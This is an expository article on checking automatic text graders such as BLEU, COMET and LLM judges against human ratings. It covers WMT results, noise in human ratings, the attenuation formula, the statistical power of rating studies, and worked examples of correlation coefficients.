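# Validating reference-based automatic graders of generated text against human ratings: correlation checks and their limits

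## What a reference-based grader does and how it is checked

A reference-based grader is a program that scores machine-written text by comparing it with a reference, which is an answer that a person wrote for the same input. Researchers use such graders for translation, summarization, dialogue and question answering, mostly because hiring people to rate the output every time a model changes is too slow and expensive. Researchers also call the grader a metric, an auto-rater or a judge. A grader that works without a reference is called reference-free.

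A grader's score substitutes for a careful reader's opinion. Before relying on it, researchers usually collect human ratings of some of the same outputs and report how well the two agree, most often as a correlation. Researchers call this check meta-evaluation; a plainer name is validation study.

A reference-based grader needs to be checked because a wrong answer can resemble the reference more closely than a right one. For example, a patient might ask how to take a medicine, and the reference answer might be "Take one tablet every morning before food for ten days." One system (a model, or one version of a model) answers "For ten days, swallow a single pill each morning and eat afterwards." Another answers "Take one tablet every morning after food for ten days." The second answer is wrong but matches nine of the reference's ten words, while the first is right and matches only four. A grader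 that measures resemblance has to infer correctness from it, and graders differ mainly in how they do this.

### Four families of grader

The simplest graders count the words or characters that the output shares with one or more references. They ignore the question or source text, and anyone can recompute their scores exactly. BLEU counts shared word sequences, while chrF counts shared character sequences and so gives "tablet" partial credit when the reference has "tablets". ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. All three score the wrong medicine answer far higher than the right one.

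A second family compares embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words in context, instead of requiring exact matches. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard examples. BERTScore aligns the words of the output with the words of the reference by the similarity of their embeddings, then computes how much of each text the other covers. YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives rarer words more weight. With these methods, "pill" earns credit when matched with "tablet". But "before" and "after" also appear in very similar contexts, so an answer that swaps them would probably lose little credit.

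Trained graders such as COMET and MetricX predict the rating a person would give. COMET-22 takes in the source text, the translation and the reference, and its developers trained it on human ratings from earlier years. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma 3 on public ratings of translations. A grader trained this way can learn that one changed word sometimes ruins an answer, but it also learns to reward whatever the raters in its training data happened to reward.

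The newest family is LLM graders, general-purpose language models that receive the question, the output, usually some scoring instructions and, in the reference-based version, the reference. They can return a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or a list of errors. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes one called TransRubric. It reads a source text, a translation, the translation instruction and optionally a reference, lists each error with its type and severity, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. An LLM grader could well detect that "after food" contradicts "before food". But the model is only prompted to use the reference, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it does. The score also varies between runs. When the team scored each of 651 translations ten times, the standard deviation for a given translation averaged 3.3 points.

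### BLEU, worked through

BLEU is the grader to understand in detail, partly because it is simple and still widely used. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it in *BLEU* in 2002. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found it in 81.5% of the machine translation papers from 2020 to 2025 that they surveyed.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's words that occur in a reference. A bad output can have high precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the output "the the the the the the the" with two references, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the largest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of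 the seven words count and the precision falls to 2/7.

BLEU applies the same rule to sequences of two, three and four words. The general term for a sequence of $n$ words is an n-gram, and the clipped precision for length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \mathrm{Count}_{\mathrm{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \mathrm{Count}(g)},$$

where $C$ runs over all the output sentences in the test corpus and $g$ over the n-grams in each. The sums come before the division, so the result describes the whole corpus and is not an average of sentence scores.

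The four precisions shrink roughly exponentially as $n$ grows, so the single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU instead combines them with a geometric mean, which amounts to averaging their logarithms.

Precision has another weakness, which is that it rewards saying very little. The two-word output "of the" gets 2/2 on words and 1/1 on word pairs against a full-length reference containing that phrase. The textbook remedy is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall misfires when there are several references. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". So BLEU uses a brevity penalty:

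$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the outputs and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each output sentence. Outputs half as long as their references keep $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of their score.

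For the medicine question, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the wrong answer has precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Their product is 3/16, whose fourth root is 0.66. The answer's length matches the reference, so its BLEU is also 0.66. The right answer has precisions of 4/12, 2/11, 1/10 and 0/9. Its BLEU is 0 because a geometric mean is zero when any of its terms is zero.

This use of BLEU is somewhat unfair. Its inventors wrote in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences will often be off. Their example is a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out when comparing systems, because every system is scored the same way and the references come from translators with different styles. Their evidence was also based on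 averages. Across five systems, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of one group of human judges.

These accidents cancel out only if they affect all the systems about equally. If one system paraphrases freely and another sticks to the obvious wording, the first consistently loses points, and a bigger corpus makes the scores more precise without removing that bias. The absolute level of a BLEU score also means little, because it depends on the number of references. On about 500 sentences, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

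### The steps of a validation study

Finding out whether such biases matter in practice requires human ratings, not just the formula. Validation studies vary a lot in their details, but nearly all follow the same five steps, and each step involves choices that can change the result.

1. Sample some outputs. Somebody picks the items (the questions, source texts or documents) and the systems that respond to them. For the 2025 study by Lavie and colleagues, an automatic difficulty estimator picked hard source texts, and about 20 systems per language pair supplied translations. Human raters then saw only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most diversely. This saves effort on near-identical translations, at the price that the results describe contested texts and not typical ones.

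2. Collect human ratings. The researchers decide who rates, what the raters get to see and on what scale they answer. Most raters in the 2025 study marked the errors in a translation and then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"). For two language pairs a formula produced the score, generally taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

3. Pair the ratings with the grader's scores for the same outputs. This sounds mechanical, but somebody has to fix the version of the grader, the prompt and the reference, and decide what happens when the grader returns nothing. It also matters whether each pair of numbers belongs to one output or to a system's average over all its outputs.

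4. Compute agreement. The candidates include several correlation coefficients, the share of pairs that grader and raters put in the same order, and, for right-or-wrong verdicts, measures that correct for chance. The resulting figure needs something to stand next to. Lavie and colleagues included a deliberately crippled grader that reads the translation but neither the source text nor the reference. On individual translations it reached 0.494, while GPT-4.1, which did read the source, reached 0.489. In that study, then, a figure near 0.49 is no evidence that a grader compared the translation with anything.

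5. Draw a conclusion. Usually this is that the grader is good enough to replace human raters for some purpose, and the purpose is nearly always wider than the sample.

The grader tested in a validation study can be similar to the grader in use but not identical. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent team validated TransRubric on public translation data by running it without references, with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model. For most of the benchmark results in the same report, however, TransRubric ran with references and averaged the scores of two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

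The team also ran a second study with the two models it relied on, using 217 source texts with three translations each. Ten annotators rated every translation, and translation experts revised those ratings into a gold standard. On the 651 possible pairs, TransRubric preferred the same translation as the gold standard 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators. This is a respectable result, especially because the annotators' ratings had gone into the gold standard. However, the study covers only Chinese and English, while the benchmark results span dozens of languages.

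### The WMT evaluation task

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs the largest regular validation study. It combines two competitions. In one, translation systems all translate the same texts and human raters score the results. In the other, research teams enter graders, which score those same translations. The 2025 edition compared 48 graders on 16 language pairs. For 2026, WMT (2026) listed 21 pairs and called for graders that find errors, predict quality scores and pick out translations with no errors. It also invited "challenge sets", which are collections of examples designed to make graders fail.

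The timing strengthened the design in 2026 because teams could not tune their graders to the human ratings. Teams had to submit their scores by 2 August, and WMT did not expect the ratings to be complete until around September. Until then, the public leaderboard showed only how well the scores agreed with simple automatic stand-ins for the ratings, which was enough to catch a broken submission file.

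Ratings going back to 2008 remain available, and developers train new graders on them, but the rating method has changed over time. Raters ranked translations against each other until 2015, scored them directly from 2016, and have since used several schemes for marking errors. The references have changed too. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In 2026, they were either machine translations that people had corrected or texts that software had generated and selected. The software-generated texts are not human answers, and the corrected translations still carry some system's wording, which could give similar systems an edge with a grader that counts shared words.

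*Hy-MT3* reprints part of the official 2026 results for eight priority language pairs. In the table below, agreement on systems measures whether the grader and the raters agree on which of two systems is better. Agreement on single outputs is a correlation between differences in score. Higher is better in both columns.

| Grader | Family | Reads a reference | Systems | Single outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
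| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM grader | no | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| chrF | overlap | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU, a BLEU variant | overlap | yes | 0.885 | 0.566 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM grader | no | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| BERTScore | embeddings | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 | 0.677 |

A strong LLM grader clearly outperforms the other types, but a grader's type guarantees little about its rank. An LLM grader built on an older model ranked below chrF, which only counts character sequences. The ranking also changes from year to year. In 2025, on the language pairs with references, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places on single outputs, ahead of every LLM grader. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising and could not fully explain it, but they gave as possible reasons that the texts were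 harder, longer and fewer, and that they covered a wider range of languages. Some of the change between the two years may come from better models, and some from a change in how agreement on single outputs was measured.

The LLM graders in the table also worked without references, so the table doesn't show what a reference would have added. The 2025 results give some idea, because they include a few graders tested both with and without references. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's o3 model, put 54.9% of pairs of translations of the same text in the raters' order when it had a reference and 49.9% when it did not. For MetricX-25, a trained grader, the gain was small, from 52.4% without a reference to 53.9% with one.

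### How often researchers check

WMT covers translation, so most people who use a grader for something else have to run their own check, and many do not. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analyzed the 3,334 papers on text generation. LLM graders appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared their LLM grader with human ratings, about a third of those that used one.

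Over the whole period, 679 papers used an LLM grader, and 254 of them (37.4%) reported a comparison with human ratings. Agreement was better on overall quality than on narrower criteria such as fluency. The counts are approximate because software identified the comparisons, and nine researchers who read a sample of 90 papers agreed with it 88.9% of the time on whether a paper reported one. The survey does not separate graders that saw a reference from those that did not, and it did not count checks on BLEU or ROUGE. A paper without its own comparison may be relying on someone else's validation of the same grader, which Yang and colleagues accept in their checklist where a public test covers the quality in question.

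That excuse is weaker for the 179 papers that used an LLM grader and also collected human ratings, but never reported a comparison of the two. In about three quarters of these papers, the grader and the human raters scored at least one of the same qualities.

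## The human ratings: how they are collected and how noisy they are

Researchers who validate a grader treat the human ratings as correct, but two people who rate the same output often give quite different scores. Changing who the raters are, or what they are shown, can change which system scores higher. Disagreement between raters also limits the correlation that any grader can reach, and a short formula gives the maximum.

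### Four rating methods

In the simplest method, raters score the output as a whole, or one quality such as fluency, on a short scale, usually 1 to 5. This works for any kind of text, but the scale is coarse, and raters who think a text is equally good can give it different scores, such as 3 and 4.

Direct assessment replaces the five-point scale with a slider from 0 to 100. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), a Microsoft team showed raters a source text and a translation and asked how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning, from "not at all" to "perfectly". The method includes some deliberately damaged translations, because a crowdworker who scores those as highly as the rest is probably not reading them.

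In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), expert raters label each error with a category and a severity instead of giving an overall score. The formula that WMT used for two language pairs in 2025 then converts these labels into a score. A translation with one major error (5 points) and two minor ones (1 point each) loses 7 points.

Most raters in the 2025 WMT study used error span annotation (ESA), a compromise in which they mark errors without categorizing them and then set the final score themselves on a slider. Two people can therefore mark identical errors and still give different scores. Between the two ends of the slider, the guidance described 33% as "flawed" and 66% as "good". *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of the same text side by side and describes each band of the scale in more detail. For example, 45–60% means the main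 ideas come through but the text needs substantial revision.

### Who rates, and what they rate

A Microsoft team concluded in 2018 that its system matched professional translators on Chinese–English news, but its raters were not expert translators and judged sentences out of context. Other researchers soon had professionals judge the same translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that professionals agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translation. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) found that professionals preferred the human version when they compared whole documents. A grader that scored the human and machine translations equally would have looked accurate against the first ratings and inaccurate against the later ones.

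Ratings of summaries have the same problem. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found almost no correlation between crowdworkers' ratings and experts' ratings. It also compares four rating methods. Scores from raters who judged a summary against the article had almost no correlation with scores from raters who judged it against a reference summary. The first group mostly followed general preferences that had little to do with the article, and they tended to prefer longer summaries. An automatic grader's measured performance depended heavily on which set of ratings it was compared with.

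One method narrows the raters' task. Someone first breaks the reference summary into single facts, and raters then decide only whether each fact appears in the output. Agreement reached 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Two earlier collections of summary ratings had averaged 0.66 and 0.49. However, these ratings measure little besides coverage of the reference. A reference-based grader measures something similar, so if the reference leaves out an important point, neither the ratings nor the grader's scores will reflect whether the output includes it.

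Even MQM combines different qualities into one score. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split the MQM total into points lost for adequacy (conveying the meaning) and points lost for fluency (reading naturally). A ranking of systems by raters' totals mostly follows whichever part varies more among those systems.

Suppose three systems lose 2, 6 and 10 points on adequacy and 3, 2 and 1 on fluency. Their totals are 5, 8 and 11, which rank them in the same order as adequacy. If three closer systems lose 2, 2.5 and 3 points on adequacy and the same 3, 2 and 1 on fluency, their totals are 5, 4.5 and 4, which rank them in the same order as fluency. A grader that measures only fluency would therefore come out worst in the first study and best in the second, even though the raters and their instructions are the same.

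Shayegh and Kazemi measure this balance as

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. In the two examples, $\beta$ is 0.94 and 0.20. Shayegh and Kazemi propose that researchers choose a value of $\beta$ and then weight the systems to reach it, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. They do not say which value is correct, because nobody knows what the full population of systems looks like. For medical leaflets one would presumably want it high.

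### How far raters disagree

Even when raters, instructions and texts stay the same, the scores vary a lot. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations on a 100-point scale. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the set-up. When a rater unknowingly scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 5 to 14 points.

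These gaps are large compared with the differences people want to measure. When raters saw one translation at a time, two raters differed by 20 points on average, while the best and fifth-best of the ten systems were only 5 points apart. One rating is therefore weak evidence of which system is better, and ranking the systems requires averaging many ratings. Showing three translations at once reduced the average gap to 17 points and cut the time per text by 31%.

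### The noise ceiling

Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation even for a perfect grader. To see by how much, suppose that each output has a true score $T$, the average that a very large pool of similar raters would give it. An actual rating is $T$ plus an error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between outputs:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

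Researchers can't observe $T$, but they can estimate the reliability of a single rating from the correlation between two raters who score the same outputs independently.

Now let $Y$ be the human rating and $G$ the grader's score, each made up of a stable part ($T_Y$ and $T_G$) and an error. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase the standard deviations. So

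$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_G, T_Y)}{\sigma_G\,\sigma_Y} = r_{\text{true}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{T_G}}{\sigma_G} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{T_Y}}{\sigma_Y} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_G\,\rho_Y}.$$

This is the attenuation formula, which dates to Charles Spearman in 1904. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the grader is perfectly consistent, the observed correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, even if the grader orders every output exactly as the true scores do. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. If the grader's scores also vary between runs, with a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling drops to 0.73.

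The formula also works in reverse. If the grader is consistent, an observed correlation of 0.55 against those ratings implies a true correlation of about 0.71. But a poor grader's correlation stays low even after the correction. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's predictions of how safe a street looks correlated at 0.26 with people's ratings, and correcting for the noise raised this only to about 0.36.

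The obvious way to raise the ceiling is to average more raters. If one rating has reliability $\rho_1$, the mean of $n$ independent ratings has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}.$$

*SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computer models of meaning, reports reliabilities of 0.25 to 0.40 for a single rater and 0.72 to 0.84 for the mean of eight. The highest correlation a grader can be expected to reach with the eight-rater mean is the square root of that mean's reliability, or 0.85 to 0.92.

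The ceiling on a grader's correlation with human ratings is an estimate, and sometimes a very rough one. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM graders with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Ratings from random halves of the raters had a median correlation of 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full set and a ceiling of about 0.30. The reported interval for the half-sample correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, would put the ceiling anywhere between 0.14 and 0.40. Ratings can also be noisier for some outputs than for others, and *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives an estimate of the ceiling that allows for this.

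A more serious problem is that the raters and the grader may make the same mistakes. If both favor longer answers, this shared bias counts as agreement and can even push the observed correlation above the calculated ceiling. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because raters who all prefer longer answers will agree closely with each other.

### Comparing a grader with one person

Many studies use agreement between two people as the target for a grader. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that this target is usually too low, because it comes from comparing two noisy ratings, while the grader is compared with an average. Uto proposes two better benchmarks: the noise ceiling and the correlation a new human rater would have with the average, $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_Y}$.

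Suppose the reliability of 0.6 in the example above came from averaging two raters. Each rater alone then has a reliability of 0.43, and the attenuation formula gives these results:

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.43 |
| A new rater with the average of the two | 0.51 |
| A perfect grader with the average of the two | 0.77 |
| One of the two raters with the average of the two | 0.85 |

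A grader that reaches 0.55 exceeds the first two figures but is still well short of perfect. The gap between a single rater's correlation and the noise ceiling can be much larger when the average covers many people. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between one trained rater's fluency scores and the consensus of 80 raters, compared with a noise ceiling of 0.99.

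The last row of the table is misleading. A rater whose ratings are included in the average correlates with it more strongly than a perfect grader would, because the average also contains that rater's errors. The effect is smaller with ten equally noisy raters, when each would have a correlation of 0.70 with an average that includes their own rating and 0.61 with the average of ten other people. The usual remedy is to compare each rater with the average of the others.

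This matters for the comparison in *Hy-MT3* between Tencent's LLM grader, TransRubric, and ten annotators. The gold standard came from the annotators' own scores, which may favour them, as the Tencent team notes. TransRubric still ranked fourth of the 11 raters with 59.9%, close behind three people who scored between 60.1% and 61.3%. But TransRubric also had an advantage, because each of its scores averaged two models, while each annotator rated only once. Random guessing would get about 50%, not far below the average annotator's 54.7%, so the result reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the quality of the grader.

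The team also reports that TransRubric is far more stable than people, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between its runs and 15.6 points between the ten annotators. But this compares ten runs of one program with ten different people. A fairer comparison would have one person rate the same translation repeatedly. The 5-to-14-point differences that Zouhar and colleagues found suggest that people would still be less consistent, though by a smaller margin. Stability also doesn't establish accuracy, since a grader that gave every translation 70 points would be perfectly stable.

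WMT's 2025 study had a cleaner human comparison. For 14 language pairs, a second person rated every translation independently, and Lavie and colleagues scored these second ratings as if they came from an automatic grader. They did this mainly for finding errors, because the ratings arrived too late for the full analysis of quality scores. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, calculated on the characters that each rater marked as wrong. The second ratings averaged 47.5 out of 100, and the best automatic grader averaged 13.5 over all 16 language pairs.

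The large human lead is an average over widely varying scores. The second person scored 93 for translations into Maasai but only 12 for Japanese and Chinese. In Maasai, raters often marked the whole text as an error, which made agreement easy. Where translations are good and the remaining errors are small, two people mostly marked different things.

The same pattern appears for "catastrophic" translations, those the first person scored below 10 out of 100. For Egyptian Arabic, the second person identified them with an F1 of 98%, compared with 84% for the best grader. For Russian, the second person's F1 was 13% and the best grader's was 16%.

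### "As well as humans agree with each other"

The noisier the human ratings are, the easier it is for a grader to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. This holds even in the fairest comparison, where the grader and a second person are both compared with the same single rater. If two people's ratings have a correlation of $\rho_1$, a perfectly consistent grader with a true correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$ has a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1}$ with one person's ratings. The grader therefore matches the human figure once $r_{\text{true}}$ reaches $\sqrt{\rho_1}$, which is 0.89 when $\rho_1$ is 0.8 but only 0.32 when $\rho_1$ is 0.1.

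In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared four LLM graders with human raters, including on a test set of 70 language pairs with two independent MQM ratings per translation. For pairs that did not involve English, where human agreement was lowest, three of the four models agreed with the human raters significantly better than the raters agreed with each other. For English–Thai and English–Hindi, agreement between the two sets of human ratings was close to zero or negative, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one set than with the other. The most likely explanation is that one of the sets was faulty. An LLM grader can help find such problems, but its agreement with the better set is weak evidence that it could replace the raters.

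On WMT's 2025 ESA ratings, Gemini agreed with people significantly worse than they agreed with each other in 20 of 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, and significantly better in 8. Nearly all the agreement figures, including those between people, were below 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, a common threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues concede that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task, but they warn against concluding that a model can replace people because it agrees with them better than they agree with each other.

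Matching the agreement between human raters is stronger evidence for a grader when that agreement is high. It suggests that replacing one rater with the grader would not make ratings of similar material much noisier, but the grader may still make different kinds of mistakes from a person. In the Egyptian Arabic data, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. The human raters consistently gave these a zero, and their alpha was above 0.90. The LLM graders gave the same translations high scores, even though the prompt explicitly required a zero. Averaging ratings from different people partly cancels out their errors, but running the same grader ten more times would repeat this error.

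### How small the rating studies were

Averaging helps only if there are enough ratings, and for a long time there were too few. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one, all on rating scales like the 1-to-5 one. The comparisons came from 41 papers at the 2019 meeting of EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common number of ratings per item was three, though a third of the experiments did not report the number.

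Card and colleagues then simulated such studies to estimate their power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With 100 items, three raters per item and a typical amount of noise, a study reached 80% only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a full point on a 1-to-5 scale. Even with unusually consistent raters, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

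Little seems to have changed by 2022. Liu and colleagues surveyed recent summarization papers and found that human evaluations typically covered 50 to 100 items. Using their own ratings, they estimated that 100 items gave a statistical power of only about 20% when two systems differed by one to two points of ROUGE, and that 500 items raised it to about 50%. Human ratings therefore often can't show which of two similar systems is better. If a grader disagrees with the ratings about such a pair, there is no way to tell whether the grader or the ratings are wrong.

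## Correlation coefficients and what each one ignores

Even with flawless human ratings, the result of a validation study depends on the statistic used to summarize agreement. Most studies report Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b. Each runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of the kind it measures. The three can differ widely on the same data.

Suppose a person and a grader both score six answers from 0 to 100. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

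| Output | Human score | Grader score | Human rank | Grader rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 4.5 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 72 | 4.5 | 5 |
| F | 85 | 68 | 6 | 3 |

Output A is very poor, and the grader scored it accordingly. The human rater gave D and E the same score, so each gets a rank of 4.5, the average of ranks 4 and 5.

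### Three coefficients on one table

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With $h_i$ for the human scores and $g_i$ for the grader's,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}.$$

The human scores and the grader's scores both average 60. The human scores deviate from this average by −50, 0, 5, 10, 10 and 25, and the grader's by −45, 15, 0, 10, 12 and 8. The products of the paired deviations add up to 2,670. The squared deviations add up to 3,350 for the human scores and 2,558 for the grader's, so $r = 2670/\sqrt{3350 \times 2558} = 0.91$.

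Output A accounts for 2,250 of the 2,670. The correlation over the other five answers is −0.14, so the 0.91 mostly reflects one very bad answer that the grader scored correctly.

Pearson's r can undervalue a grader. Suppose people rate six outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a grader gives them 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The grader puts the outputs in the same order as people do, but r is only 0.91 because the relation is curved.

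Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. The average rank is 3.5, the products of the deviations add up to 4, and the squares add up to 17 and 17.5. So $\rho = 4/\sqrt{17 \times 17.5} = 0.23$. Many textbooks give a shortcut based on $d_i$, the difference between the two ranks of each output:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The shortcut formula is exact only when there are no ties, and here it gives 0.24. Output B lowers the coefficient most. It moved from second-lowest to the top, which contributes 16 of the 26.5 total in squared differences. Output A now counts only as the lowest, no matter how bad it is.

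Kendall's tau-b looks at pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if person and grader put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ and $D$ for the numbers of such pairs, and $T_h$ and $T_g$ for the pairs tied only in the human scores or only in the grader's,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_g)}}.$$

Six outputs make 15 pairs. Eight are concordant (five of them involve A), six are discordant, and one is tied because the person rated D and E the same. So $\tau_b = 2/\sqrt{15 \times 14} = 0.14$. Tau-b counts every reversed pair equally, however far apart the two outputs are. It is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a tau-b of 0.14 doesn't by itself indicate worse agreement than a rho of 0.23.

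The choice of coefficient should depend on how people will use the scores. Someone who uses a grader to pick the better of two answers needs the right order within pairs, while someone who averages scores also needs the gaps between them to be about right. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, recommend reporting both Pearson and Kendall when both properties matter. Combining different coefficients into one summary is riskier. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives a median correlation of 0.69 between LLM graders and experts across 13 studies, but ten of those studies reported Pearson's r and three reported Spearman's rho.

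### What all three miss

None of the three coefficients measures whether the grader's scores are at the right level. A grader can add 20 points to every score, or halve every difference between scores, without changing any of the coefficients. Pearson's formula subtracts each average, which removes the constant offset, and divides by the spread, which removes the change of scale. The other two coefficients use only ranks or pair orders, which stay the same.

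Other measures do catch these changes. Mean bias is the average of $g_i - h_i$, and mean absolute error is the average of $|g_i - h_i|$. The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in several versions. The one for absolute agreement splits the variance of all the scores into three parts:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

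Here $\sigma^2_{\text{output}}$ is the variance from differences between outputs, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance from one rater scoring higher overall than the other, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. The next table applies these measures to the six answers. In the last row, every grader score moves halfway towards the grader's average of 60, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 67.5.

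| Grader's scores | r | rho | tau-b | Mean bias | Mean absolute error | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 | 7.3 | 0.92 |
| 20 points added | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.14 | +20 | 20.0 | 0.68 |
| Differences halved | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 | 11.7 | 0.71 |

(The first ICC is slightly above r only because six outputs give a rough estimate of the variances.) Mean bias does not detect the halving, because the grader now overrates the bad answers and underrates the good ones by amounts that cancel out. The absolute error and the ICC detect both changes. However, output A inflates the ICC of the original scores as much as it inflates Pearson's r.

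A small absolute error can also mislead. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores of six language models with those of 12 people on several benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average error was about 10% of the scale for both sentence similarity and summaries, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.91 for sentence similarity and only 0.58 for summaries. If most outputs are about equally good, a grader that gives them all the same middling score will have a small error even though it can't tell them apart.

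Rank order and absolute agreement came apart clearly in an experiment on office work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, had GPT-4o-mini score documents that employees of a clothing retailer had written with AI help. It followed a scoring guide and had no reference answer. Eight trained people scored 96 of the documents again. For action plans, worth up to 22 points, the grader's ranking was close to theirs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79. For a second task, worth up to 20, the correlation was 0.58. But across both tasks the grader scored 4.9 points higher than the people on average, and the ICC was 0.56. (The ICC between the people was lower still, at 0.47.)

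The offset did limited harm to the experiment's intended comparison. Farach and colleagues wanted to know which of two groups wrote better documents, and they found no significant difference in the grader's bias between the groups. If the bias is equal, it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, though 48 documents per task can't rule out a modest difference in bias. Generous scoring was a problem on the second task, where 68% of the documents got full marks and the scores could no longer separate them. The planned comparison of averages on that task showed no significant difference between the groups.

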